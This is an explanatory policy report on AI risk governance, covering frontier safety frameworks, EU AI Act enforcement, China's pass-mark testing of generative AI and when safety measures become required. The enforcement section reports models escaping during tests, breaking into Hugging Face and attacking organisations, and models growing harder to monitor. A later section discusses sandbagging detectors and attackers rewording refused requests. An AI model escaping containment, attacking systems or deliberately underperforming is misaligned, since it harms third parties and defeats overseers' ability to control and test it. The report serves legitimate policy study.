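Other assessments also find that frameworks fall short of established practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All the scores were low, and the lowest was 8%. The paper attributes this to the field being young, while the other industries had decades to develop their methods. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so they are weaker evidence about what companies do. They also predate most of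 the changes that the Code may have prompted. Anthropic, for example, did not publish its separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" until December 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls company frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use. It also reports that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them, partly because no standardised external audit exists. The Code only partly addresses this, since signatories must review their own adherence at least once a year and record any departures, but each company remains the main judge of its own compliance.

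### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies first define a risk threshold, which describes how much harm is too much. They would use it to help set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. They would then base most release decisions on the capability thresholds, because tests of capability are more reliable than estimates of risk.

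In an invented example, a company allows a new model to raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing €1 billion of damage by at most one percentage point. Experts estimate that 200 criminal groups attempt such attacks, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding in a given year.

1. Without the model, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 200 × 1/20,000 = 1%.
2. The company's limit is therefore 1% + 1% = 2%.
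3. Each group may have a chance of at most 2% ÷ 200 = 1 in 10,000, which is double its chance without the model.
4. Experts judge that a model would double a group's chance once it could solve half of the eight-hour exercises, so the company puts its capability threshold there.

The company can now explain the eight-hour figure in terms of an amount of harm. METR's template uses the same figure for a different reason. It is meant to identify models that can carry out damaging attacks at a cost comparable to, or lower than, that of hiring human experts. This is a sensible warning sign, but it does not measure how many more attacks would succeed or how much damage they would do.

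The derivation depends heavily on its estimates. If the model made attacks cheap enough to attract another 200 groups, the yearly chance would reach 2% and use up the company's whole limit, even if no group became any better at attacking. The fourth step is probably the weakest, because the experts would have to map benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm, and METR warns that there is no clear mapping.

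*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes managing risk quantitatively, using measurable indicators and clearly defined thresholds, based on practice in other high-risk industries. METR quotes one of its examples of an overall limit, which is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Taken literally, that would permit about one such event every ten years. Britain's guideline limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is once in 5,000 years. The harms are different and the 10% is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why a company might prefer not to publish a number.

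The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept as open problems. Quantitative models can already help a company explain why it set a tier where it did, but they are not yet reliable enough to base a release decision on without a large margin for error.

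### Should providers choose their own tiers?

The triage company also chose its own limit, but other people could count the patients it harmed. The provider of a general-purpose model chooses the tier, the test, the margin and often how to report the result. GovAI's October 2026 report concludes that biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare because providers use this discretion to choose different methods, baselines and formats.

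Suppose two companies measure how much their models help beginners plan laboratory work, using a harmless substitute for dangerous experiments. In both studies, beginners with the model complete 40% of the tasks. One company compares them with beginners who had only a textbook and completed 10%, so it reports a fourfold improvement. The other compares them with beginners who had a search engine and completed 25%, so it reports a 1.6-fold improvement. The models performed equally well, but an official who saw only the two ratios would think one was far more dangerous.

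GovAI also finds that evaluations have concentrated on standard public releases and have covered trusted access programmes less consistently, although these programmes can change a model's risk profile substantially. A company might give selected laboratories a version with fewer restrictions, and tests of the public version would then provide little information about the risks of the less restricted one. The report recommends testing these programmes, reporting how well safeguards resist misuse, and using a standard format for results. It also recommends that companies name a response for each capability threshold, so that everyone knows in advance what will happen when a model reaches it.

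The argument for letting providers set their own tiers is that nobody knows where to set tiers that will last. In August 2025, the tier for automated AI research in METR's template began with machine learning projects that take experts eight hours. By November, the template had raised the figure to 40 hours and called for stricter security. A regulation that used the August figure would have no longer matched the template within about three months.

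The same change can be read as an argument against flexibility, because a threshold that rises whenever models approach it will never stop a developer. METR has no model to sell, but a developer with a finished product would have a strong reason to conclude that its old tier was too cautious. The Code requires a signatory to log how and why it changed its framework, which will expose a convenient change to the AI Office but won't prevent it.

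Companies need to be able to change their tests and tiers as models and attacks change, and a compulsory benchmark could soon become too easy. The case for letting them use incomparable baselines seems much weaker. GovAI's reporting proposals would barely reduce companies' flexibility, since two companies could use the same format and still set different tiers. Some of the proposals need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

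Martino Lena proposes something similar for value judgements. The AI Office would publish a list of the value judgements developers cannot avoid, and each provider would explain what it decided on each. One entry could be how to count refusals. Officials could then see which companies were consistently lenient, without telling any of them what to choose. This would work only if providers described their decisions candidly. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, an open letter to EU leaders raises the same difficulty about the existing rules. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

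### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require a company to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine for a large company at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the same as for most duties on high-risk systems. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that a spokesman emphasised in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code, but a signatory that ignores its own framework loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

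The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). It sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

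Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, reports that the Commission wanted evidence of how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These are sensible subjects for a first request because an official can tell from documents whether a company has this evidence much more easily than whether it has set a risk tier at the right level.

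The Commission is also acquiring ways to test models itself. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how the Commission gets technical access to models and selects independent experts, according to a summary of the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium that includes GovAI. If the AI Office ran the same test on every company's model, it could compare the results even though the companies' own reports differ.

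A company's employees may know whether it lowered its safety margin after a disappointing result, which tests will not reveal. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The first serious dispute concerns models that escaped during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents occurred, whether they affected the EU, and how each has since changed its risk assessments and safety practices. Uuk notes that the Commission also wants information on reports that new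 models are becoming harder to monitor.

These incidents test how far the duty to keep risk acceptable applies before a model is released. Measure 4.2 covers the development and use of a model, and the Code requires risk assessment throughout a model's life. But the Act exempts research activities, and a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, while people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

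## What does a standard with numerical pass marks measure?

In Europe, the developer of a general-purpose model chooses its own tests and capability tiers, but China's standard for generative AI services specifies both the test and the passing score. A provider must ask its model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of 31 listed problems. The 90% is a minimum pass rate, meaning the smallest share of test items on which a system must do what the specification requires.

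### From a ban to a percentage

The legal duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 prohibits several kinds of content. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", but does not describe the assessment.

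In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, filled that gap with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the recommended national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

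Its list of risks follows Article 4 almost point by point:

| Point in Article 4 | Subject | Types of risk in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information | 8 |
| 2 | Discrimination | 9 |
| 3 | Intellectual property and business ethics | 5 |
| 4 | Other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy | 7 |
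| 5 | Accuracy and reliability, for uses such as medical information | 2 |

The standard allows a margin of error that Article 4 does not. A model could give 100 prohibited answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, because the 90% pass mark applies to the model as a whole. Each of those answers would still be unlawful, and Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

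### How a provider runs the test

The provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each type of risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider decides how to distribute the remaining 870. The bank has to cover every language and type of content that the service offers, and the provider updates it at least once a month.

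Reviewers then draw questions at random, put them to the model and count the acceptable answers. Software that searches for keywords or classifies text checks a second sample. The training data has its own tests:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | None |
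| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | Was 4,000 items in total |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable | Was 10% of all data |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | None |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | Was separate tests for keywords and classifiers |
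| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | None |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | None |

The requirement in the last row prevents a model from passing by refusing every question. Such a model would never produce prohibited content, so it would score 100% on the main test, but it would fail this one by refusing all 300 of the questions it should answer. These questions come from a separate bank that covers subjects such as Chinese history, the political system, gender and health.

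None of the percentages changed between 2024 and 2025, but some are now only informative. The 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources are "shall" requirements in the main text of both versions. The national standard moved the refusal percentages, and the 96% and 98% marks for training data, from the main text to an appendix. The contents page of the Chinese original, the 国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), marks both appendices as informative. They also contain the sample sizes and the list of 31 risks, which was normative in 2024. The main requirement therefore depends on a list and a test method that the standard offers only for reference.

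The national standard omits a clause from the 2024 document, TC260-003, that instructed providers to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for AI that can help with malware and biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 also set a threshold for suspending users who entered prohibited material, at three times in a row or five times in a day. The national standard lets the provider choose the number.

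### From a score to a filing number

Under the 2024 document, a provider assessed its service against each clause, attached evidence and submitted a report when it filed. It could do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. A self-assessment had to be signed by the people responsible for the company, the assessment and the assessment's legal part. If the service failed a clause, the overall result became "partially met", and the provider could still argue that a different measure achieved the same effect.

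The national standard leaves out these reporting rules. According to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing. Its appendix marks each item compliant or non-compliant. The standard doesn't specify what the authorities should do about a service that fails an item.

According to a guide for companies in Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial internet regulator passes a filing up to the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which publishes a number for each service whose filing succeeds. A company that only connects its app to a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration. By 31 October 2026 the authorities had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice requires apps to display the model's name and its filing or registration number,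 but does not require a test score.

Following a recommended standard is voluntary, but providers of the services that Article 17 covers must file. A provider that wants to launch such a service therefore has a strong reason to meet the standard's pass marks.

The Ministry of Public Security inspected filed and registered services during 2026 and warned in December that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. According to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the ministry found that most operators focused their protections on reducing wrong outputs and lacked verifiable control over how outputs and data are used. More than 60% of companies had problems with training data, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). The 90% test measures only a model's outputs, so these findings don't show that the services would have failed it.

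### What 900 out of 1,000 proves

Suppose a model gives exactly 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a pass rate *p* and a sample of *n* questions, the usual approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

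Here the square root is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0095, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives about 0.019, so the true pass rate is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. The same calculation for a model that refuses exactly 95% of 300 questions gives a wider range, from about 92.5% to 97.5%, because the sample is smaller.

A model slightly below the standard can pass by luck, and one exactly at the standard can fail:

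| True pass rate | Chance of at least 900 acceptable answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

For a single test this is a respectable result, since nearly every model with a true rate of 88% or lower would fail. But the appendix does not limit the number of attempts. A provider whose model has a true rate of 89% would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five separate samples. To be 95% confident of a true rate above 90%, a regulator could require about 916 acceptable answers instead of 900, and count only the first attempt.

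All of this assumes that the question bank is a fair selection of the questions that matter. The formula accounts only for chance in which questions are drawn from the bank. If the bank omits a dangerous subject, drawing more questions from it will not correct the omission.

### The rule of three

A 90% pass mark suits faults that a service can survive. For a catastrophic fault, the acceptable failure rate would be far lower, and a tester would hope to see no failures. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, which a simple rule can quantify.

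If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p ≈ 3.
4. The upper bound is therefore p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

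A model with no failures in 300 tests could still fail 1% of the time, and one with no failures in 1,000 tests could fail 0.3% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion hours without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests to show a rate below one in a million.

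A computer can put three million questions to a model fairly quickly, but a person who spent one minute judging each answer would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work. Software can judge the answers instead, but it also makes mistakes. If it recognises only half of the bad answers, finding none in three million tests shows that the failure rate is below two in a million, rather than one in a million.

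Independence is even harder to achieve. A tester could produce three million questions by rewording each of the 2,000 in the bank 1,500 times, but a model that handles one version well will probably handle most of the others well. The reworded questions would be much weaker evidence than three million unrelated ones.

### What the percentage leaves out

Every unacceptable answer counts the same, so a rude remark about an occupation lowers a model's score as much as advice that could kill someone. For some risks, including endangering a person's physical or mental health, the minimum is 20 questions, or 1% of a 2,000-question bank. A model that failed all 20 and 5% of the rest would still score about 94%. A separate pass mark for each type of risk could prevent this, but a random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about ten of those 20. Even ten acceptable answers out of ten would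 be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

A random sample also poorly represents a determined attacker, who can keep rewording a refused request. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, which meets the standard, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 versions then has a 64% chance that at least one gets through. The main text requires providers to monitor inputs for malicious attacks, but it sets no pass mark for resisting them.

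Repeated use has a similar effect without any bad intent. Suppose a service answers ten million questions a day, one in 1,000 resembles the questions in the bank, and the model fails 10% of those. The service would produce 1,000 unacceptable answers a day. With 10,000 questions a day, it would produce one. The pass rate and the required mark are the same in both cases, although the standard requires the number of monitoring staff to match the scale of the service.

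The weakest point is probably how well the test questions match the ones people actually ask. The provider can write its own question bank and its own rules for recognising each risk. Clause 5.1 also sensibly suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but the standard does not require the provider to keep the final test questions separate. If the provider uses the same questions for both improvement and final testing, a score of 98% may show mainly that the model has learned those questions. Monthly updates reduce the problem only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

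### What a pass mark does well

One advantage of a pass mark over a general duty to keep risk acceptable is that a small company can read the standard and plan the work. For a text-only service, the manual checks cover 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions. At two minutes each, they would take one person about five weeks. Under Europe's draft risk management standard, the same company would first have to decide what level of risk is acceptable and defend its choice.

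An outsider can also check the result. An inspector who has the questions, the answers and the rules for judging them can repeat the count and dispute individual answers. A company's statement that it considered a risk carefully is much harder to dispute. The CAC added 133 filings in September and October 2026 alone, and a regulator handling that many cannot study a long safety argument for each one.

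Scores can also be used to compare models, but only if the models answer the same questions, which the standard does not guarantee. If one company scores 93% and another 91% on questions they each wrote themselves, the difference means little. An authority or an independent laboratory could test both models on the same unseen questions, and the standard lists oversight departments and outside evaluators among its users. Keeping the questions hidden would also make it harder to train a model for the test.

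Pass marks also need to change as the technology changes. A 90% pass rate may have been demanding for some models in February 2024, but the figure stayed the same in the national standard.

### The political list and the method

The calculations would be the same for any other list of 31 risks, such as kinds of medical error. In a note to its translation of TC260's document, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some of the listed risks as widely recognised, namely bias, the disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement. It considers the rules on discussing China's political system and history, however, to be specific to the country's "tightly censored" internet.

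Another government could therefore adopt the sampling and the two-sided refusal test without the list. It would still have to set its own question quotas, because the existing ones give some risks more weight than others. "Harming the national image" belongs to a type of risk that needs at least 50 questions, while endangering someone's health needs only 20.

The political categories also affect what a good score means. A true statement about a government failure could count as harming the national image, so a provider might raise its score by making the model less informative. A model cannot simply refuse to discuss Chinese history, because the standard also includes questions that it should answer. But the test on those questions counts only refusals, so a model can pass it with evasive or one-sided answers.

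## When is a safety measure established enough to be required?

China's 90% pass mark stays the same until a committee changes it. European laws often refer instead to the "state of the art", so that duties become stricter as engineers learn more, without anyone amending the law. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting its requirements. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires evaluations using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

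Researchers keep publishing new safety methods, and at some point a method becomes established enough that a company breaches its duty by not using it. The draft risk management standard and the Code of Practice differ widely on when that happens.

### Good practice or the forefront

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, in its Slovenian edition, takes its definition of "state of the art" from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary for standards bodies. The term refers to the stage that technical capability has reached at a given time, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". The draft adds a note that this means what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology". It does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. According to the draft's introduction, a provider takes the state of the art into account when deciding whether its system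 is suitable for sale.

The glossary in the European Commission's Code of Practice defines "best practice" as the methods of assessing and reducing risks that providers of the most capable models accept as best. It defines the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology".

The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, work out how a harm could come about and estimate the risk, but their safeguards only have to be "appropriate", and best practice can be enough for that. The Code also accepts a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a model that cannot write a working program probably does not need the newest test of cyberattack skills.

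Suppose researchers publish a detector in January 2028 that checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model has recognised a test and is behaving differently because of it. A university reproduces the results in March, but by June no company uses the detector routinely. That month, one company is testing both a general-purpose model with systemic risk and recruitment software built on that model.

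If the final version of prEN 18228 keeps the draft's definition, the company can leave the detector out when it tests the recruitment software, because the detector is not yet generally accepted. For the general-purpose model, the company would probably have to use the detector or something at least as good, because the Code requires at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately scoring badly (sandbagging). By 2030, the detector might be good practice for recruitment software but out of date for the general-purpose model.

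Part of this difference comes from the Act, which includes the words "generally acknowledged" in its rules for high-risk systems but not in Article 55. But Article 55 requires "standardised" protocols, and methods at the forefront of research are rarely standardised. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that the Code requires more than the law does. Signatories would have a weaker case because they agreed to the Code's definition.

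### Three levels in the Kalkar decision

Germany's Constitutional Court described the choices for deciding when a safety measure is established enough to be required almost fifty years ago. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The case reached the Constitutional Court because a lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria.

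The German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act. The judges compared three ways for a law to refer to technical knowledge:

| Wording in the law | What officials and judges have to establish | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practising engineers think | The law lags behind new technology |
| State of the art | Which techniques are advanced, even without general recognition or practical confirmation | The facts are harder to establish and assess |
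| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | What current science shows to be necessary | The rules have to keep up with science as well as engineering |

The draft standard uses the term "state of the art", but its note about generally accepted good practice is closer to the German category of "generally recognised technical rules". The Code's "best practice" also fits that category, although it depends on the opinion of the companies concerned rather than the whole profession. The Code's "state of the art" is somewhere between the German "state of the art" and existing scientific knowledge, because it includes the forefront of research.

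The judges defended open wording as a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". They thought a rigid safety standard would hold back both technical development and the protection of rights. They accepted some legal uncertainty and acknowledged that parliament was leaving agencies and courts to decide what the words meant in practice. They also accepted a residual risk, so an authority could license a reactor without absolute certainty that it would never cause damage. But the more serious the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be.

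This reasoning only partly supports open wording for AI. At Kalkar, a public authority had to grant a licence before anyone could build the reactor, so officials interpreted the open words. With AI, the model's provider interprets them first, and the AI Office may examine that interpretation only later. Open wording therefore gives the provider much more freedom than it gave the reactor's builder.

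### Who decides where the forefront is?

Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine which measures are state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when to raise expectations. The memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Marta Ziosi, a co-author, helped lead the drafting of the Code, so the memo is well informed, but it is not an official interpretation.

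Eder and colleagues base their main argument on the Code's glossary. Providers establish best practice by accepting it, so if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, something other than their acceptance has to establish it. Eder and colleagues conclude that this should be scientific discussion among a wider group of experts, including academics and civil society. Anyone could then advance the state of the art with sufficiently robust evidence, such as peer-reviewed results, independent reproduction or a structured survey of expert judgement.

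The argument is convincing as a reason why companies should not have a veto. It is less helpful when the experts disagree, as they often do in a field without a stable consensus, and for those cases the memo relies on three tests and a decision by the AI Office. The tests, which Eder and colleagues base on precedents in EU law, are:

- **Availability:** providers can technically adopt the measure now.
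- **Proportionality:** the measure offers the best balance of effectiveness and burden. If the risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more expensive measure.
- **Verifiability:** independent people can check the claim, using documented methods and, for experiments, results that they can reproduce.

The availability test brings the Code's definition closer to the German "state of the art". Under this test, companies don't have to use a check that scientists know would be valuable but that nobody can build yet.

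The Future Society (2026), an AI policy organisation that worked on the memo with Oxford researchers, describes the process in three steps. First, monitoring identifies gaps in current risk management. Companies, academics or anyone else then develop measures to fill those gaps and send the evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the Office assesses the evidence and announces any change. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission, helps the Office where necessary.

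The AI Office would also keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. A task force of signatories can already tell providers about changes, but a register would inform researchers and others outside that group. It would probably also shorten disputes, because a company that had left out a listed measure would have to explain why, and an official would no longer have to prove from scratch that the measure was state of the art.

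### Encryption and the detector

Encryption, unlike the invented detector, is a mature measure. The Code lists it among the measures for protecting a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model. The Code specifies at least 256-bit security for stored parameters.

| Test | Encrypting stored parameters | Detecting that a model has recognised a test |
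|---|---|---|
| Availability | Passes: companies can buy the tools | Probably passes: the method is public, but a company needs specialists to run it |
| Proportionality | Passes: it costs little compared with losing the model | Depends on the model |
| Verifiability | Passes: an auditor can inspect the settings and try to read a copied file | Passes only in part: the university used models that researchers had trained to hold back |

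Encryption passes all three tests, although it is far from the forefront of research. The tests show whether a measure is reasonable to require, but the AI Office would still have to compare the measure with what companies already do before calling it state of the art. Encryption doesn't need that comparison because the Code lists it among its security measures. A company may depart from the listed measures if it achieves the same objectives another way.

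Suppose the detector catches 80% of models that hold back and wrongly flags 10% of those that do not. If 5 models in every 100 hold back, it will flag 4 of them, along with 9 or 10 of the other 95, so only about 30% of its alarms will be correct. A clean result is more useful, because only about 1% of the models that pass will be holding back, compared with 5% of all models.

If each alarm takes two weeks to investigate, the detector is hard to justify for a small model that performs badly at everything, but much easier to justify for a large model that writes excellent software yet does surprisingly badly in cyberattack exercises. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities doesn't alone show that the detector is unnecessary, because a model that was holding back would also score low.

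The detector is weakest on verifiability. Independent researchers have confirmed that it recognises models trained to hold back, but a model that learned to hold back on its own might show different signs. The Code calls this a question of external validity, meaning whether a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. The 5% is also a guess, and a different figure would change how many alarms are correct.

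The AI Office could reasonably require the detector for the large model in addition to older tests. A false alarm would delay the company by two weeks, whereas replacing proven tests with the detector might lead it to release a dangerous model. This difference is also a good reason for the Code to require methods at the forefront of the field for assessing risks but only "appropriate" measures for reducing them. A company can fairly safely run an unproven test alongside older ones, but it should not rely on an unproven safeguard alone.

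### Evidence that only the companies have

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code with documents from AI companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages are useful evidence of what providers accept, but they do not show that the measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management is still limited.

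The companies may have better evidence, since they can test their newest models before anyone else and see how people use them. But they do not always have a reason to share it. Suppose a company discovers a more reliable test for dangerous capabilities. If it tells the AI Office, the Office may add the test to the register, and the company will then have to run it, or something as good, on its later models. The company might disclose a test that is cheap for itself and expensive for its competitors, but keep quiet about one that would delay its own releases. The AI Office would then see a biased selection of the available methods.

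The Future Society recommends secure channels for submitting evidence. It would also let a provider disclose only part of a method if full publication would create security problems or make the method less effective. Partial disclosure is sensible for a test that attackers could study, but it makes verification harder. A few experts can check the method under a confidentiality agreement, but they will probably miss mistakes that a larger group would find. A small provider also cannot run a test whose essential details are secret, so the AI Office would have to give it access or accept that some providers cannot use the test.

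The Code also helps officials judge whether a measure is established enough to require, because signatories must keep records of their important risk decisions. If they rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, they must also be able to justify the choice when the AI Office asks. Officials can use these records to compare companies' reasons, although a company that decided not to mention a better method is unlikely to have recorded it.

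### Too fast to plan for, or too slow to protect anyone

A company needs time to adopt a new test. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, including time to design the test, run it and analyse the results. If the AI Office added a method to the register ten days before a planned release, a strict reading of the Code could delay the release by several weeks. If the Office added another method during that delay, the release could be postponed again.

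A start date for each entry would solve most of this. For example, a new method could apply to evaluations that begin at least three months after its listing, with a shorter period if an existing test has stopped working. The company would know in January what it had to use in April. But models released in the meantime would go through weaker tests, which is easier to accept when the new test is a small improvement than when it reveals a danger the old ones miss.

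A definition based on general acceptance has the opposite problem. If every company waits for most of the others to adopt an expensive test, the test never becomes good practice, however well it works. The problem is worst on the least understood topics, because a duty to follow generally accepted practice requires very little of a provider when engineers have not agreed on any practice. An article in The European Files on the work of JTC 21 reports that some topics still lack maturity or scientific consensus, which makes requirements hard to define.

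Harmonised standards can make this delay longer. According to a recital of the EU AI Act, they are normally expected to reflect the state of the art, but a committee can write down only what it knows at the time. A standard cited in 2028 might prescribe a test that is no longer state of the art by 2032. A company that used the test in 2032 would still benefit from the presumption of conformity, unless the Commission had restricted or withdrawn the citation.

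Safety measures can also stop working. OpenAI found that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less reliable, so a method that belonged in the register one year might not belong there the next. The AI Office would therefore have to remove outdated entries quickly, as well as add new ones. Otherwise, a company could cite the official register to defend a test that no longer detects anything.

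## How does a research finding become a requirement?

A company could learn from an official register which methods count as state of the art, but not exactly what it must do with them. Research papers describe what someone tried and how well it worked, usually with several caveats. For a standard, somebody has to turn this into a short sentence that a company can follow and an auditor can check.

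While the AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung urged AI safety researchers to prepare for this work. They observed that new safety practices are often vague and differ between companies, and that standardisation defines them precisely enough for newcomers to adopt and laws to require. One reader replied that standards mainly spread good practice from the leading companies to the rest, and that it is hard to influence the leaders through them. Turning recent research into requirements is therefore an unusual use of standards, since even the leading companies may not have adopted the method yet.

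### The AI Standards Lab

Koen Holtman, a standards expert, led a pilot project on this problem in March 2023 at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety. The project became the AI Standards Lab, which describes itself as a bridge between safety research and government work on AI regulation. It set out to speed up JTC 21's drafting of standards for the AI Act. A contribution goes through roughly these steps:

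1. Analysts review the research literature on a safety problem.
2. They sort the findings into risk sources, harms and risk management measures.
3. They rewrite each finding in the language of standards, using an internal style guide.
4. The text goes to the committee, for example as a checklist of risks.
5. The committee's experts discuss and revise it, and national standards bodies later comment on the full draft.

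A risk source is essentially what many safety standards call a hazard.

The Lab is small. For 2024 it advertised two or three full-time research posts at $25 to $35 an hour, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a $200,000 grant to it. At $30 an hour, the grant would pay about three analysts for a year.

### A catalogue written to be copied

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) published the Lab's catalogue for general-purpose AI, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. It has about 43 pages of entries in seven chapters: model development, evaluations, attacks and failures, agency (systems that pursue goals), deployment, cybersecurity, and the impacts of AI. They do not claim that the list is complete.

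Every entry has a type, a title and a short description. This is one of the shortest, with the description paraphrased:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Risk source |
| Title | Benchmark leakage or data contamination |
| Description | A developer may train or fine-tune a model on data related to an evaluation. The evaluation can then become unreliable, especially if the data contains the test's questions and answers. |

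Five more entries cover particular kinds of leak. A model's training data may include a test's raw material, a translation of the test, the instructions given to the people who built the test, or the correct labels. It may also include test questions that users type in after the model's release, if the developer trains on those conversations.

Five other entries describe measures, such as searching the training data for known tests and publishing how much of a test the data contains. Test creators can also add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that makes copies of the test easier to find.

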